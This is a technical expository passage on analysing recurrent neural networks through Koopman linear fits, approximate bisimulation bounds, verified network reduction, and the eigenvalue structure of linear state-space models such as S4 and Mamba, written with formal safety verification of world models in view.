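| Snapshots | Fitted slope | Predicted long-run behavior |
|---|---|---|
| evenly spread from −1 to 1 | 1.23 | divergence from zero |
| settled states at both attractors | 1.00 | every state stays where it is |
| states close to the positive attractor, with a constant term | 0.17 | one attractor, at 0.9575 |

Only the third fit contains an attractor, and it is simply the local linearization.

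A larger dictionary improves the one-step prediction but not the long-run one. If we add h³ to the dictionary and use the evenly spread states again, the first row of A gives

h(t+1) ≈ 1.733h(t) − 0.845h(t)³

The linear model explains 99.8 percent of the variance. Yet the eigenvalues of A are about 0.975 ± 0.301i, so the linear system rotates once every 21 steps and grows by 2 percent per step. From the positive attractor, it predicts 0.917, 0.791, 0.589, 0.324, 0.019 and −0.300. The stored bit would therefore flip by itself within six steps, whereas the network keeps it forever.

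The error arises because the linear system treats h and h³ as independent variables, and after the first step the predicted h³ is no longer the cube of the predicted h. We can prevent this by recomputing h³ from the predicted h after each step. The corrected model has attractors at ±0.931, close to the true ones, but it is no longer linear. Bolager and colleagues do the same in their networks, which map back to the original state and apply the tanh units again at every step. This can give good forecasts, but the eigenvalues of A alone no longer determine where the model settles.

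### Why one linear system can't hold two attractors

A better dictionary can't fully solve the problem. Since a linear system can't have two isolated fixed points, the only hope is to place a network's attractors at separate points on a line or plane of fixed points. Liu, Ozay and Sontag (2023), in *Properties of Immersions for Systems with Multiple Limit Sets*, prove that continuous observables can't do this under the following conditions:

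- The system is a differential equation on a path-connected set of states, and no trajectory leaves the set.
- Every trajectory stays in a compact part of the set, so it neither runs off to infinity nor approaches a state outside the set.
- There are at most countably many limit sets. These are the sets that trajectories approach in the long run, such as fixed points and cycles, and they include saddles and repellers.

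If continuous observables follow a finite-dimensional linear system under these conditions, they take the same set of values on every limit set. With two or more limit sets, the observables can't be one-to-one, so we can't recover the state from them.

The proof uses the fact that basins in a linear system are closed sets, meaning they contain their borders. If the observables separated the limit sets, these basins would divide a connected set into countably many separate closed pieces, which a theorem by Wacław Sierpiński rules out.

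The one-unit network is a map, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, but a short argument gives the same result. Suppose continuous observables Ψ satisfy Ψ(F(h)) = AΨ(h) for every h between −1 and 1. Since Ψ is bounded on this interval, repeated multiplication by A can magnify the difference between two values of Ψ by at most a fixed factor, over any number of steps. For a tiny positive h, Ψ(h) is close to Ψ(0), so Ψ must stay close to Ψ(0) as the state moves from h to 0.9575. Since h can be as small as we like, Ψ(0.9575) must equal Ψ(0). By symmetry, Ψ(−0.9575) does too, so the observables have the same value for both stored bits.

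Liu and colleagues extend their result to observables learned from data. If there are enough snapshots and they are close enough together in time, no continuous observables that distinguish two limit sets can fit all the data exactly. This applies to both polynomials and neural networks. It doesn't rule out fits with a small error, which analysts usually have.

### What escapes the limit

One option is to fit a separate model in each basin. The function φ from the Hartman-Grobman theorem can be extended to the whole positive basin of the one-unit network, where it satisfies φ(F(h)) = 0.166φ(h). This gives an exact linear model with one variable. But close to zero, where the network doubles the state at each step, halving h makes φ about six times as large, so φ grows without limit as h approaches the basin's border at zero. *Linearizability of Flows by Embeddings* (Kvalheim and Arathoon,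 2023) proves that in continuous time, any continuous one-to-one linearization of an attractor's basin goes to infinity at the basin's border. A small error in the linear variables can therefore matter a great deal near the border.

Another option is to allow discontinuous observables. The sign of h is an exact eigenfunction of the one-unit network with eigenvalue 1, because tanh(2h) always has the same sign as h. Together, sign(h) and φ(|h|) follow a two-variable linear system and determine every nonzero state. If we set both to zero at h = 0, they represent the entire network exactly. However, finding these observables requires locating the border between the basins, which takes most of the effort in a large network.

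We can also give up on recovering the state. Its sign alone predicts the stored bit at all future times, and a specification may refer only to that bit. For the differential equation ẋ = x − x³, with attractors at ±1, Liu and colleagues give a continuous observable on the nonzero states, 1/x² − 1, which decays at rate 2. It shows how far the state has settled but not which attractor it is approaching.

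The condition on trajectories leaves one more exception. *Koopman Embedding and Super-Linearization Counterexamples with Isolated Equilibria* (Arathoon and Kvalheim, 2023) constructs planar systems that have any finite number of isolated fixed points and a smooth, one-to-one linear representation, which disproved a common claim in the Koopman literature. The construction works because some trajectories run off to infinity, and it doesn't help with stored memories. Kvalheim and Arathoon show that a system on a connected state space has no continuous linear representation of the whole system if it has even one compact attractor whose basin isn't the whole space. A continuous-time network that stores a bit has two such attractors.

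### Analyzing trained sequence networks

In *An Operator Theoretic Approach for Analyzing Sequence Neural Networks*, Naiman and Azencot (2023) proposed global linear fits as an alternative to fixed-point analysis, which they criticize for being local. Their method expresses the hidden states in terms of their principal components and fits one matrix that maps each state to the next. The fit uses only the hidden states, not the inputs.

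Their first network was a GRU with 256 units that classified film reviews with 87 percent test accuracy. From 64 reviews, they obtained four eigenvalues with modulus above 0.99: 0.9999, 0.9965 and the pair 0.9942 ± 0.0035i. The time constants are about 10,000 words, 285 words and, for the pair, 172 words. Projecting the states onto the first two eigenvectors highlighted positive words such as "amazing", and projecting them onto the complex pair's eigenvectors highlighted negative words such as "mess". Another eigenvector responded to phrases such as "not bad".

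The eigenvalues don't establish Naiman and Azencot's conclusion that the attracting surface has more dimensions than the line attractor that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found. If a network's states rest at points (s, s²) along a curve, the attractor is one-dimensional, but a linear fit needs two eigenvalues of 1 to keep all these points in place. Naiman and Azencot's fit also has no constant term, so one of the eigenvalues near 1 may only represent the average state.

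Padding may also have affected the eigenvalues. The reviews were padded to 1,000 tokens, but fewer than 2 percent of them have 800 words, according to the earlier preprint, Naiman and Azencot (2021), *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*. If the state hardly changes during the padding, the snapshots taken then push the eigenvalues toward 1, as the settled states did in the one-unit network.

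The linear fit matched the network's classification for more than 99 percent of the reviews. But the published formula predicts each state from the network's true previous state, which already contains nearly all the evidence from the review, so the test doesn't show that the linear system could classify a review on its own. The squared one-step error averaged 0.095 of the state's squared size, so a typical error was about 31 percent of the state's size.

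The second network was an LSTM autoencoder, which compresses a heartbeat recording and then reconstructs it. It was trained only on normal heartbeats, so a large reconstruction error indicates an abnormal one. The linear model's typical one-step error on this network was only about 7 percent. Four pairs of eigenvectors each reproduced a different feature of the normal heartbeat, such as its minimum near the start or its later peak, while principal components did not separate these features. This is better evidence for the method because Naiman and Azencot passed the projected states through the network's own decoder.

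They also compared the two methods on a copying task, in which a network reads three digits and has to reproduce them after 30 blanks. Once the network had read the digits, the global fit predicted the remaining states by itself and gave over 80 percent accuracy. A linearization at one fixed point with blank input had a Jacobian close to the identity, so its state barely changed, and it usually got none of the answers right. The global fit did better on this task, but a fixed-point analysis would normally use many points.

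### Comparing networks by their linear fits

In neuroscience, the most prominent current use of these fits is to compare systems. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues introduced Dynamical Similarity Analysis, or DSA, in 2023. It is the distance that Huang and colleagues used to compare the dynamics of their 3,400 networks. It has three steps:

1. Combine each recorded state with several earlier ones. This helps when the recording covers only some of the units.
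2. Reduce the number of dimensions and fit a linear map to each system, which gives matrices A₁ and A₂ of the same size.
3. Find the rotation or reflection C that minimizes ‖A₁ − CA₂Cᵀ‖, where the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The minimum is the distance.

The third step is necessary because the units of one network have no natural correspondence to those of another. Since C can only rotate or reflect, the distance depends on more than the eigenvalues. The non-normal matrix with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.8) has the same eigenvalues as the diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0.8, but the distance between them is 0.95. DSA can therefore distinguish a network that temporarily amplifies disturbances from one that doesn't.

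Ostrow and colleagues showed that DSA can separate recurrent networks with different dynamics and match networks with equivalent dynamics in cases where comparing the geometry of their states gives the wrong answer. For this purpose, the linear fit only has to capture differences between the systems and doesn't have to predict the distant future.

The comparison still has to capture differences between the systems rather than between the samples. With the plain fits in the table above, the distance between evenly spread states and settled states from the same one-unit network would be 0.23. Analysts should therefore record both networks under matching conditions and compare the result with the distance between two recordings of the same network.

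A similar error can occur when two identical networks look different because they receive different inputs. In 2025 Huang, Ostrow and colleagues extended the method with InputDSA, which fits one matrix for the recurrent dynamics and another for the effect of the input, and compares both. They applied it to networks trained by reinforcement learning and found that successful networks had similar dynamics, while unsuccessful ones varied more. They also used it on recordings from rats making decisions, and identified a change from activity driven by the evidence to activity driven by the recurrent dynamics. Because the reinforcement-learning networks control agents, the method could also be useful for comparing world models, but a small distance between two models would not prove that they have the same attractors.

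### Controlling the error

The fit to h and h³ produced a rotation that the network doesn't have. Residual dynamic mode decomposition, which Matthew Colbrook and Alex Townsend introduced in 2021, can detect such spurious eigenvalues. For each eigenvalue λ and approximate eigenfunction g, it computes the residual

√( Σ|g(h′) − λg(h)|² / Σ|g(h)|² )

where the sums run over the snapshot pairs. A true eigenfunction has a residual of zero. For the spurious rotation, the residual is about 0.29, and for the plain fit with slope 1.23 it is about 0.23, so a threshold of 0.05 would reject both. The sign of h has a residual of zero, but the method can find it only if the dictionary can represent it.

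In 2023, Nüske, Peitz and colleagues bounded the error that limited data causes in extended dynamic mode decomposition. With a chosen probability, the estimated matrix lies within a stated distance of the one that unlimited data would give. For independent samples, this distance shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of snapshots. In the one-unit network, 10,000 random states give a slope within about 0.005 of 1.2256, at 95 percent confidence. More data make the slope more precise, but the model still predicts divergence. A complete bound must also include the error due to the dictionary.

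Even a complete bound of this kind usually covers the average error over sampled states, but a safety proof requires a bound that holds for every state. For example, the observable tanh(10,000h) is a continuous approximation to the sign of h, and assigning it eigenvalue 1 predicts that its value stays constant. For evenly spread states, the root-mean-square error of this prediction over one step is about 0.003. But for a state near 0.00005, the value rises from 0.49 to 0.79 in one step. A steeper function reduces the average error further, while the largest error remains about 0.30. The error is concentrated at the border between the two basins, where a small disturbance can determine which bit the network stores.

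In 2024, Köhne, Philipp and colleagues proved bounds that hold for every state, for a version of the method that uses kernel functions centered on the samples. The bounds depend on the largest distance from any state to the nearest sample and on the smoothness of the dynamics. The number of samples needed to cover the state space grows exponentially with the number of units, as does the number of boxes in a completeness proof. For a large network, samples alone can't provide a useful bound over the whole state space, so a proof has to use the network's equations or be restricted to a much smaller set of states.

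## Proving that a reduced model tracks the full network

A spectral submanifold, a chain of local linear systems or a Koopman fit may predict a network well on test trajectories. To use such a reduced model in a safety proof, we must also show that its output stays within a fixed distance of the network's output for every permitted initial state and input sequence. Control theorists have a precise definition of this relation and a standard method for proving that it holds.

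### Approximate bisimulation

Two systems are bisimilar if each can match every move of the other while their outputs stay identical. A network and a linear approximation of it almost never give identical outputs, so Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, allow a difference. They use a relation R that pairs states h of one system, here the network, with states r of another, here the reduced model. The relation is an approximate simulation with precision ε if every pair (h, r) in R meets two conditions:

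- The outputs at h and r differ by at most ε.
- For every move the network can make from h, the model has a move from r, under the same input, and R pairs the two new states.

The model approximately simulates the network if R also pairs every starting state of the network with a starting state of the model. If R still meets all the conditions when the network and model swap roles, the two systems are approximately bisimilar.

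Every run of the network then has a matching run of the model that stays within ε of it at every step. So if all the model's reachable outputs are more than ε away from the unsafe outputs, the network is safe too. Proving that something can happen in the network, such as that some plan reaches a goal or that a failure in the model also occurs in the network, requires the reverse guarantee, that every run of the model has a matching run of the network. The model must also end up more than ε inside the goal or the unsafe set. Facts about the model's internal structure, such as its number of fixed points, don't transfer to the network.

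The precisions of successive simulations add. If a linear model simulates the network with precision 0.01 and a finite model simulates the linear one with precision 0.02, the finite model simulates the network with precision 0.03. An analyst can therefore simplify a network in stages.

The usual way to find R is with a simulation function S(h, r). S is at least as large as the difference between the outputs, and the reduced model always has a transition that keeps S from increasing. All pairs with S ≤ ε then form an approximate simulation relation with precision ε. *Approximate bisimulation relations for constrained linear systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) also defines the two-way relation as a level set of a function that satisfies Lyapunov-like inequalities. Unlike an ordinary Lyapunov function, which measures how far one system is from its attractor, S measures how far apart two systems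 can get.

For finite systems, a computer can find the largest such relation. It starts with all pairs of states whose outputs are within ε of each other and repeatedly deletes any pair with a move that the model can't match. For systems with infinitely many states, this procedure may never finish, so analysts look for a simulation function instead.

### The tracking bound

Let F be the network's map and G the reduced model's map, on the same state space for now. Suppose that:

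1. The network never leaves a region D.
2. |F(h) − G(h)| ≤ e for every h in D.
3. |G(h) − G(r)| ≤ c|h − r| for all states h and r, with c below 1.

If the network is at h and the model is at r, the gap after one step satisfies

|F(h) − G(r)| ≤ |F(h) − G(h)| + |G(h) − G(r)| ≤ e + c|h − r|

From equal starting states, the gap is therefore at most e after one step, e + ce after two, and always below

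e/(1 − c)

If the starting states differ by d, we add cᵗd to the error bound after t steps. The larger of |h − r| and e/(1 − c) is a simulation function that fits this argument.

For the one-unit network h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)), let D be the interval from 0.8575 to 1, and let G be the linearization at the attractor in D. The network maps D into the interval from 0.937 to 0.964, so a trajectory that starts in D stays there. The Taylor remainder is at most 0.0046 on D, and the slope of G is c = 0.166, so the gap between the trajectories of the network and G from the same starting point stays below about 0.0055. The largest actual gap is 0.0036, reached after one step from 0.8575.

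The margin of 0.0055 matters even in this small example. After the first step, the linear model is always above 0.9408. This proves that the network is above 0.93, since 0.9408 exceeds 0.93 by more than the margin. It doesn't prove that the network is above 0.94, and the network can be at 0.937.

A reduced model usually has fewer state variables than the network. Let V be the matrix that turns a reduced state r into a network state. If |F(Vr) − VG(r)| is at most e for every r the model can reach, and the network, rather than the model, contracts by a factor c on a region that contains both h and Vr, then by the same calculation |h − Vr| stays below e/(1 − c).

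For non-normal Jacobians, the result also depends on how we measure distance. For the matrix with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.8), the bound doesn't apply in the ordinary distance. It does apply in the earlier weighted distance, which counts the second unit five times as much and gives a c of about 0.968. If the second unit has a mismatch of 0.001 at every step, the weighted gap stays below 0.155. The actual error in the first unit approaches 0.05, so the bound holds but is about three times too large.

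### Where the bound fails

At a saddle or repeller, distances grow along the unstable directions, so c is above 1. In the one-unit network, starting states of 0.0001 and −0.0001 end up 1.9 apart. We can handle this by giving the model several possible moves near the border between the basins, as in the three-state model at the start, where the middle box can lead to any box. The model can then match the network, but we can no longer prove which attractor a state near the border will reach.

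Alternatively, we can exclude starting states close to the border and bound how much a gap grows before the state reaches a contracting region. A small gap grows about fourfold by the time the state reaches the attractor if it starts at 0.1, but about 370-fold if it starts at 0.001. A guarantee that covers states closer to the border therefore requires a more accurate model.

Along a continuous attractor, c is close to 1, so the bound becomes very large. If c is exactly 1, the bound grows at every step. We can state the guarantee for a fixed number of steps, or let the model's stored value drift by a small amount in either direction at each step. In both cases, the uncertainty about the stored value grows with time.

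A value of c close to 1 also shrinks the region that each linear model can cover. Within a radius ρ of a fixed point, e is at most ½Mρ², where M bounds the curvature. To keep the gap below a tenth of ρ, we need

ρ < 0.2(1 − c)/M

With M = 0.5, the limit is 0.33 for c = 0.166 but only 0.004 for c = 0.99. At c = 0.99, covering a line attractor of length 2 would take at least 250 local models.

Switching between local models can add error because the network and the reduced model may be on opposite sides of a border between two regions, where different linear rules apply. If these rules differ by up to j near the border and both contract, the bound rises to (e + j)/(1 − c). The difference can be large. At h = 0.5, the one-unit network's linearization at zero predicts 1, while the one at the attractor predicts 0.88.

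One remedy is to let the model use either rule within a band around the border, with the band as wide as the possible gap. But the number of runs to check can double with every step spent in the band. *Symbolic Models and Control of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems* (2012) applies approximate simulation to systems that switch between linear rules with constant terms. In *Approximate Simulation Relations for Hybrid Systems*, Girard, Julius and Pappas (2007) extend simulation functions to systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switches, and give effective algorithms for several classes.

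Finally, the bound covers only the inputs for which we computed e and checked that the network stays in D. A single input of −2 takes the one-unit network out of D and may flip its bit. We can enlarge the set of permitted inputs, but e grows with the set. Allowing inputs between −0.1 and 0.1 raises the bound from 0.0055 to about 0.015. Developers can also block inputs outside the set while the system runs, though this restricts what the agent can do.

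If the model receives rounded inputs, they won't exactly match the network's. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems* (2022) relaxes the definition to allow this mismatch. In the one-unit network, rounding each input by up to μ adds about 0.1μ to the bound.

### Guaranteed reduction of feedforward networks

Most results on neural networks concern feedforward networks, which keep no state. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) shrinks such a network by merging neurons in the same layer. Two neurons can merge if they have the same activation function, the same bias, and the same total weight from each merged group in the previous layer. For example, if one neuron has weights of 1 and 3 from two merged neurons and another has weights of 2 and 2, both totals are 4, so the two neurons always receive the same input from that group.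 The smaller network computes exactly the same function as the original, and Prabhakar gives an algorithm that finds the smallest network this merging can produce.

Few trained networks have weights that match so exactly. Prabhakar therefore also allows the biases and total weights to differ by up to δ, and bounds the resulting error layer by layer. If E is the bound after one layer, the bound after the next is

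2aE + b

where a is the number of neurons in the largest layer times the largest absolute weight times the steepest slope of the activation function. The constant b is proportional to δ. After k layers, the bound is b((2a)ᵏ − 1)/(2a − 1). The published formula has (2/a)ᵏ in place of (2a)ᵏ, but the recursion in the proof gives the latter.

This bound grows quickly with depth. With 50 neurons per layer, weights of up to 0.1 and slopes of up to 1, it is about 111,000b after six layers. Prabhakar reports no experiments, so it isn't known how far the bound exceeds the actual error.

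Running a recurrent network for k steps is like passing its state through k identical layers, so the same recursion applies, with 2a in place of c. The bound stays finite as k goes to infinity only if 2a is below 1. For 1,000 tanh units, this would require every weight to be smaller than 0.0005, which rules out permanent memory.

Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks and Application to Assured Neural Network Compression*, measure the error more directly by joining the original and compressed networks into one larger network that outputs the difference between them. They then compute a set that contains all its outputs for the permitted inputs, and take the largest difference in this set as the precision ε.

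Xiang and Shao tested the method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that uses 45 small networks. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, which they replaced with two layers of 10. They then enlarged the unsafe set by ε and tried to verify one safety property for 27 of the networks.

| Result from the compressed network | Networks | Precision ε | Result from the original network |
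|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 18 | 0.0013 to 0.0254 | safe |
| undecided | 6 | 0.0369 to 0.1838 | safe |
| undecided | 3 | 0.0018 to 0.0067 | unsafe |

The method never classified an unsafe network as safe. It failed to prove the safety of six safe networks, and these had the six largest values of ε, so the precision was the limiting factor.

Verifying all 27 original networks took about 2,240 seconds, compared with 13 for the compressed ones. But the nine undecided cases still require the original networks, which brings the total to about 1,800 seconds, a saving of 19 percent. Computing ε also requires analysing the joined network, which contains the whole original, and Xiang and Shao list no separate time for this. The method is more worthwhile if the same ε can be used for many properties.

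A later paper, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems Using Guaranteed Neural Network Model Reduction* (Xiang and Shao, 2023), applies the same idea to a feedback loop, where errors can build up over time. In its example, a feedforward controller keeps a car at a safe distance from the car ahead. Xiang and Shao reduced the controller from five layers of 20 neurons to two layers of five. Following all possible states of the two cars for 300 control steps then took 1.1 seconds instead of 12.4. The method adds the reduced controller's possible error at every step, so it doesn't require the loop to contract, but without contraction the set of possible states can grow too wide to prove anything.

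A flaw in the published version affects its guarantee. Xiang and Shao define the precision ρ as the largest distance between the two controllers' outputs, but then widen the small controller's outputs by only ρ/2 in each direction. If the small controller always outputs 0 and the original always outputs 1, ρ is 1, and the widened range of −0.5 to 0.5 doesn't include 1. Widening by ρ would fix this, but the safety check would have to be repeated with the wider range. A proved bound is valuable here because a controller can perform well on average and still have bad orbits, as some of the simplified pendulum controllers did.

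In *Reduced-Order Neural Network Synthesis with Robustness Guarantees*, Drummond, Turner and Duncan (2021) use convex optimization to choose the smaller network's weights so that a proved bound on the worst-case error is as small as possible. Their examples are tiny, such as a network with four layers of four neurons reduced to three layers of three. They describe the bounds as conservative and leave scaling to large networks as an open problem. They note that the method can be generalized to recurrent networks, but they don't do this.

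### Reducing recurrent networks

For recurrent networks, the closest result from 2024 to 2026 seems to be Shakib (2025), *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation*. Recurrent equilibrium networks consist of a linear system connected to a layer of activation functions, and they contract by design. Training also produces a matrix P that defines a distance in which the network contracts.

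Shakib reduces the state from n variables to any smaller number m. The columns of an n × m matrix V span the space that the reduced state can represent, and a second matrix

Wᵀ = (VᵀPV)⁻¹VᵀP

projects the network's state onto that space. This is a perpendicular projection in the distance defined by P, so it never lengthens a displacement. The reduced network therefore keeps the proved contraction rate for every V with independent columns. Shakib then adjusts V repeatedly to make the linear part more accurate, though without a proof that the adjustments converge. The number of activation functions stays the same.

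This gives a contraction rate for the tracking bound but no value for the one-step mismatch e. Shakib leaves to future work how error in the linear part relates to error in the output trajectory, and notes that error bounds exist for simplified continuous-time networks of this type. Since the full network's contraction rate is known, bounding e in the same distance would complete the argument. The result still wouldn't cover permanent memory, because these networks contract everywhere.

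### From fixed points to a sound abstraction

To turn a fixed-point description into a sound abstraction, a verifier would have to prove five things:

1. The list of attractors in the region of interest is complete, including cycles.
2. Each attractor has a certified region from which states converge to it.
3. In each region, the reduced model's one-step error has a proved bound.
4. The model includes every transition between regions that any permitted input sequence can cause.
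5. The probability that noise breaks any of these conditions has a proved upper bound.

The first requirement is needed if the model assumes every run ends at a listed attractor. The three-state model is sound without it because the model allows any move from the middle box, so an unknown attractor there would not contradict it. But we can prove less as we treat more of the state space this way.

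We can meet all the requirements for the positive memory of the one-unit network. Suppose the input stays between −0.1 and 0.1, and each step adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01. We already know that the unit has exactly three fixed points without input, and it has no cycles because its map is increasing. If the noise never exceeds 0.066 in magnitude, a state between 0.8575 and 1.05 stays in that range for any permitted input. The linear model, given the same inputs and noise, then stays within about 0.015 of the network. The probability that the noise exceeds 0.066 in magnitude at any point in 1,000 steps is about 4 × 10⁻⁸, so the bit survives and the bound holds over those steps with probability at least about 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁸.

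Some verifiers work only with finite models, which requires rounding the state to a grid. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems* (2007) studies when a control system has an approximately bisimilar model with countably many states. For the one-unit network, a grid spacing of 0.01 adds about 0.006 to the bound, and 15 cells cover the original interval D. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of units.

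For larger systems, researchers have demonstrated parts of this chain separately:

| Requirement | Examples of what has been demonstrated | What is missing for trained recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete list of attractors | all 17 fixed points of a rank-2 network | a complete list of cycles and chaotic attractors |
| Certified regions | 20 variables with known, sparse equations; 2 to 4 when a network defines the dynamics | regions of useful size for hundreds of densely connected units |
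| Error per region | feedforward networks with 300 hidden neurons | a bound on how far the reduced state can drift |
| Transitions under all inputs | 300 steps of a six-variable driving problem, if the widening is corrected | sequences of actions in a learned state space |
| Noise allowance | the one-unit network above | bounds for noise that depends on the state |

Much of the theory for the noise allowance already exists. *Approximate Bisimulations for Constrained Linear Systems* (Girard and Pappas) treats linear systems with bounded disturbances. *Approximation Metrics based on Probabilistic Bisimulations for General State-Space Markov Processes* (Abate, 2011) surveys ways to measure the distance between discrete-time random processes, and is closer to what an RSSM needs.

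No one seems to have met all five requirements for a single trained recurrent network of practical size. The separate demonstrations can't simply be combined, because they concern different systems and rely on different assumptions. For instance, fixed points are easier to list in a low-rank network, while the largest certified regions rely on known equations in which each variable depends on only a few others. A developer who wants to meet all five requirements would have to choose an architecture that makes them all feasible.

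## Using networks whose recurrence is linear

A developer can avoid linearization by choosing a network whose recurrence is already linear. In a state-space model, the state follows a linear rule, and the nonlinear layers come before and after the recurrence. We can solve this recurrence exactly, but it can't store information the way a tanh network does. A world model with this recurrence also stops being linear once it runs on its own predictions.

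### What we can solve exactly

Take the recurrence

h(t+1) = Ah(t) + Bu(t)

Under a constant input u, a fixed point has to satisfy (I − A)h* = Bu. If 1 is not an eigenvalue of A, the matrix I − A has an inverse and there is exactly one fixed point:

h* = (I − A)⁻¹Bu

If 1 is an eigenvalue, there is either no fixed point or a continuum of them. Either way, we can find all the fixed points without a numerical search.

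Applying the rule repeatedly gives the whole trajectory:

h(t) = Aᵗh(0) + Σ Aᵗ⁻¹⁻ˢBu(s)

where the sum runs over the steps s from 0 to t − 1. Under a constant input, this becomes h(t) = h* + Aᵗ(h(0) − h*), which holds at any distance from the fixed point. If A is stable, meaning that all its eigenvalues have modulus below 1, every state converges to h*, so the basin of attraction is the whole state space. The Jacobian is A everywhere, whatever the input, so we only have to compute one set of eigenvalues.

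For a stable A, we can also find exactly which states the network can reach. Suppose that the state starts at zero and every component of the input stays between −m and m. The effects of past inputs add up, so we can choose each input separately to push the state as far as possible in a direction w. The upper limit of wᵀh is then

m Σ |wᵀAᵏB|₁

where k runs from 0 to infinity and |·|₁ is the sum of the absolute entries. The state can get as close to this limit as we like but never exceed it. The limits for all directions together determine the reachable set, apart from its boundary. For the single unit h(t+1) = 0.9h(t) + u(t) with inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, it consists of all values between −1 and 1.

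This calculation avoids the wrapping effect. Suppose A rotates the plane by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a factor of 0.9, and each of the two units receives its own input between −0.1 and 0.1. If we enclosed the state in an upright box after every step, the box would grow without bound, because 0.9 × √2 is above 1. The formula gives a limit of about 1.196 for each unit. The first unit therefore stays below 1.2 for every input sequence, but some sequence pushes it above 1.19.

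### How the main designs choose their eigenvalues

Gu, Goel and Ré introduced S4, the model that made this approach popular, in 2021. It starts from a differential equation with matrices Ã and B̃ and a step size Δ. Holding the input constant during each step gives

A = exp(ΔÃ) and B = (A − I)Ã⁻¹B̃

An eigenvalue ã of Ã becomes exp(Δã), so the recurrence is stable if every ã has a negative real part. S4D, a common diagonal version, initializes the eigenvalues to ã = −½ + iπn for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. With Δ = 0.01, every mode then has a time constant of 200 steps, and the nth mode completes a turn in 200/n steps. S4 runs a separate recurrence for each input feature, while its successor S5 uses one diagonal recurrence that takes all the features as input.

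Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, tested whether the differential equation is necessary. They started with a stack of ordinary tanh recurrences separated by nonlinear layers, and removed the tanh from each recurrence. Accuracy rose on all four tasks for which they report this comparison, from 43.9 to 50.4 percent on one of them. They then made A diagonal and wrote each eigenvalue as

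λ = exp(−exp(ν) + iθ)

The modulus is exp(−exp(ν)), which is below 1 for every ν, so training can't make the recurrence unstable. Enforcing stability this way raised accuracy from 65.4 to 93.5 percent on a task that requires tracing a path through an image.

The final design, called the linear recurrent unit, also scales the input to each mode, initially by √(1 − |λ|²), because modes with eigenvalues near 1 otherwise accumulate very large values. Its accuracy was within 3 percentage points of the published S4 results on all six tasks of a benchmark for long sequences. It is the most convenient of these designs to analyze because an analyst can read the eigenvalues directly from the parameters.

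### When the matrix depends on the input

Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, lets the input change the matrix. Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, give a form of its recurrence that we can rewrite for a single unit as

h(t+1) = a(u)h(t) + (1 − a(u))h*(u), where a(u) = exp(−Δ(u)ℓ)

The decay rate ℓ is a positive constant and Δ(u) is the step size, which now depends on the input. The input therefore sets both a target h*(u) and what fraction of the way the state moves toward it. When Δ is large, the target replaces the old state, and when Δ is near zero, the target has little effect and the unit keeps its state.

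For a known input sequence, the recurrence is still linear in h, with products of different matrices in place of the powers of A. But each input's matrix now has its own eigenvalues, and each input also changes how much every earlier input contributes to h, so we can no longer find the reachable set by choosing the worst input for each step separately.

Because Mamba's matrices are diagonal, their joint spectral radius is simply the largest absolute value of any entry. Each unit always moves part of the way from its current value to a target, so a unit that starts between its lowest and highest targets stays between them. This proves bounds on each unit's value, but the units can't reach every combination of values within those bounds because they all receive the same input.

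The range doesn't hold if a can be negative, because the state then overshoots its target. For example, if a is −0.9 and the input switches the target between 0 and 1, the state can reach any value between −9 and 10. If the matrices are full instead of diagonal, their products can grow even if each matrix is stable, as in the two-unit network with alternating actions.

### Where exactness ends

A complete model stacks several recurrences with nonlinear layers between them, and some of the exact results still hold. If each recurrence has a fixed, stable matrix and the layers between are continuous, a constant input makes the first recurrence settle, so the second receives a nearly constant input and settles too, and so on. The stack therefore has exactly one fixed point, which attracts every state. If the layers are also differentiable, the eigenvalues of the stack are those of the separate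 recurrences, because no layer influences an earlier one.

The reachable set can no longer be computed exactly, because the inputs to the second recurrence are nonlinear functions of the first one's state. These inputs form a complicated set, and successive inputs depend on one another. An analyst can enclose them in a simpler set, but this gives only an outer bound on the reachable set. Gating adds curvature by multiplying one signal by another. In a stack of Mamba layers, the first layer's state also affects the second layer's recurrence matrix, so the stack isn't linear in its full state even for a known input sequence.

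A bigger change occurs when a world model's prediction becomes its next input. If the prediction is u = g(h), the recurrence becomes

h(t+1) = Ah(t) + Bg(h(t))

which is an ordinary nonlinear recurrent network. Take the stable linear unit h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + 0.5u(t), which has one attractor for each constant input. If we feed back u = tanh(2h), the fixed points satisfy h = tanh(2h), so they are zero and ±0.9575, as in the one-unit network. The slope is 1.5 at zero and about 0.58 at the other two, so the loop stores a bit that the linear unit alone would forget.

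We can rule this out by limiting the slope of g. In a single unit with coefficients a and b, the loop contracts if |a| + |b|L is below 1, where L is the steepest slope of g. In the example this sum is 1.5. A developer could keep it below 1, but the loop would then lose its permanent memory. Without this limit, the analyst again needs the methods for nonlinear networks.

### How quickly a linear recurrence forgets

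Like any network that contracts everywhere, a stable linear recurrence can't store a bit indefinitely. If a stored value is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, less than a tenth of it remains after 22 steps. With a factor of 0.999, this takes about 2,300 steps.

In *The Illusion of State*, Dadwal shows that forgetting can start more slowly than the eigenvalues suggest. The memory after k steps is proportional to kᵐ⁻¹ρᵏ, where ρ is the largest modulus of any eigenvalue and m is above 1 only if the matrix lacks a full set of eigenvectors. For example, m is 2 for the matrix with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9). A value of 1 in the second unit produces k × 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ in the first after k steps, which peaks at about 3.9 and takes 63 steps to fall below 0.1. The diagonal designs have m = 1 within each layer, but two layers with the same eigenvalue can together produce this effect if the connection between them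 is roughly linear.

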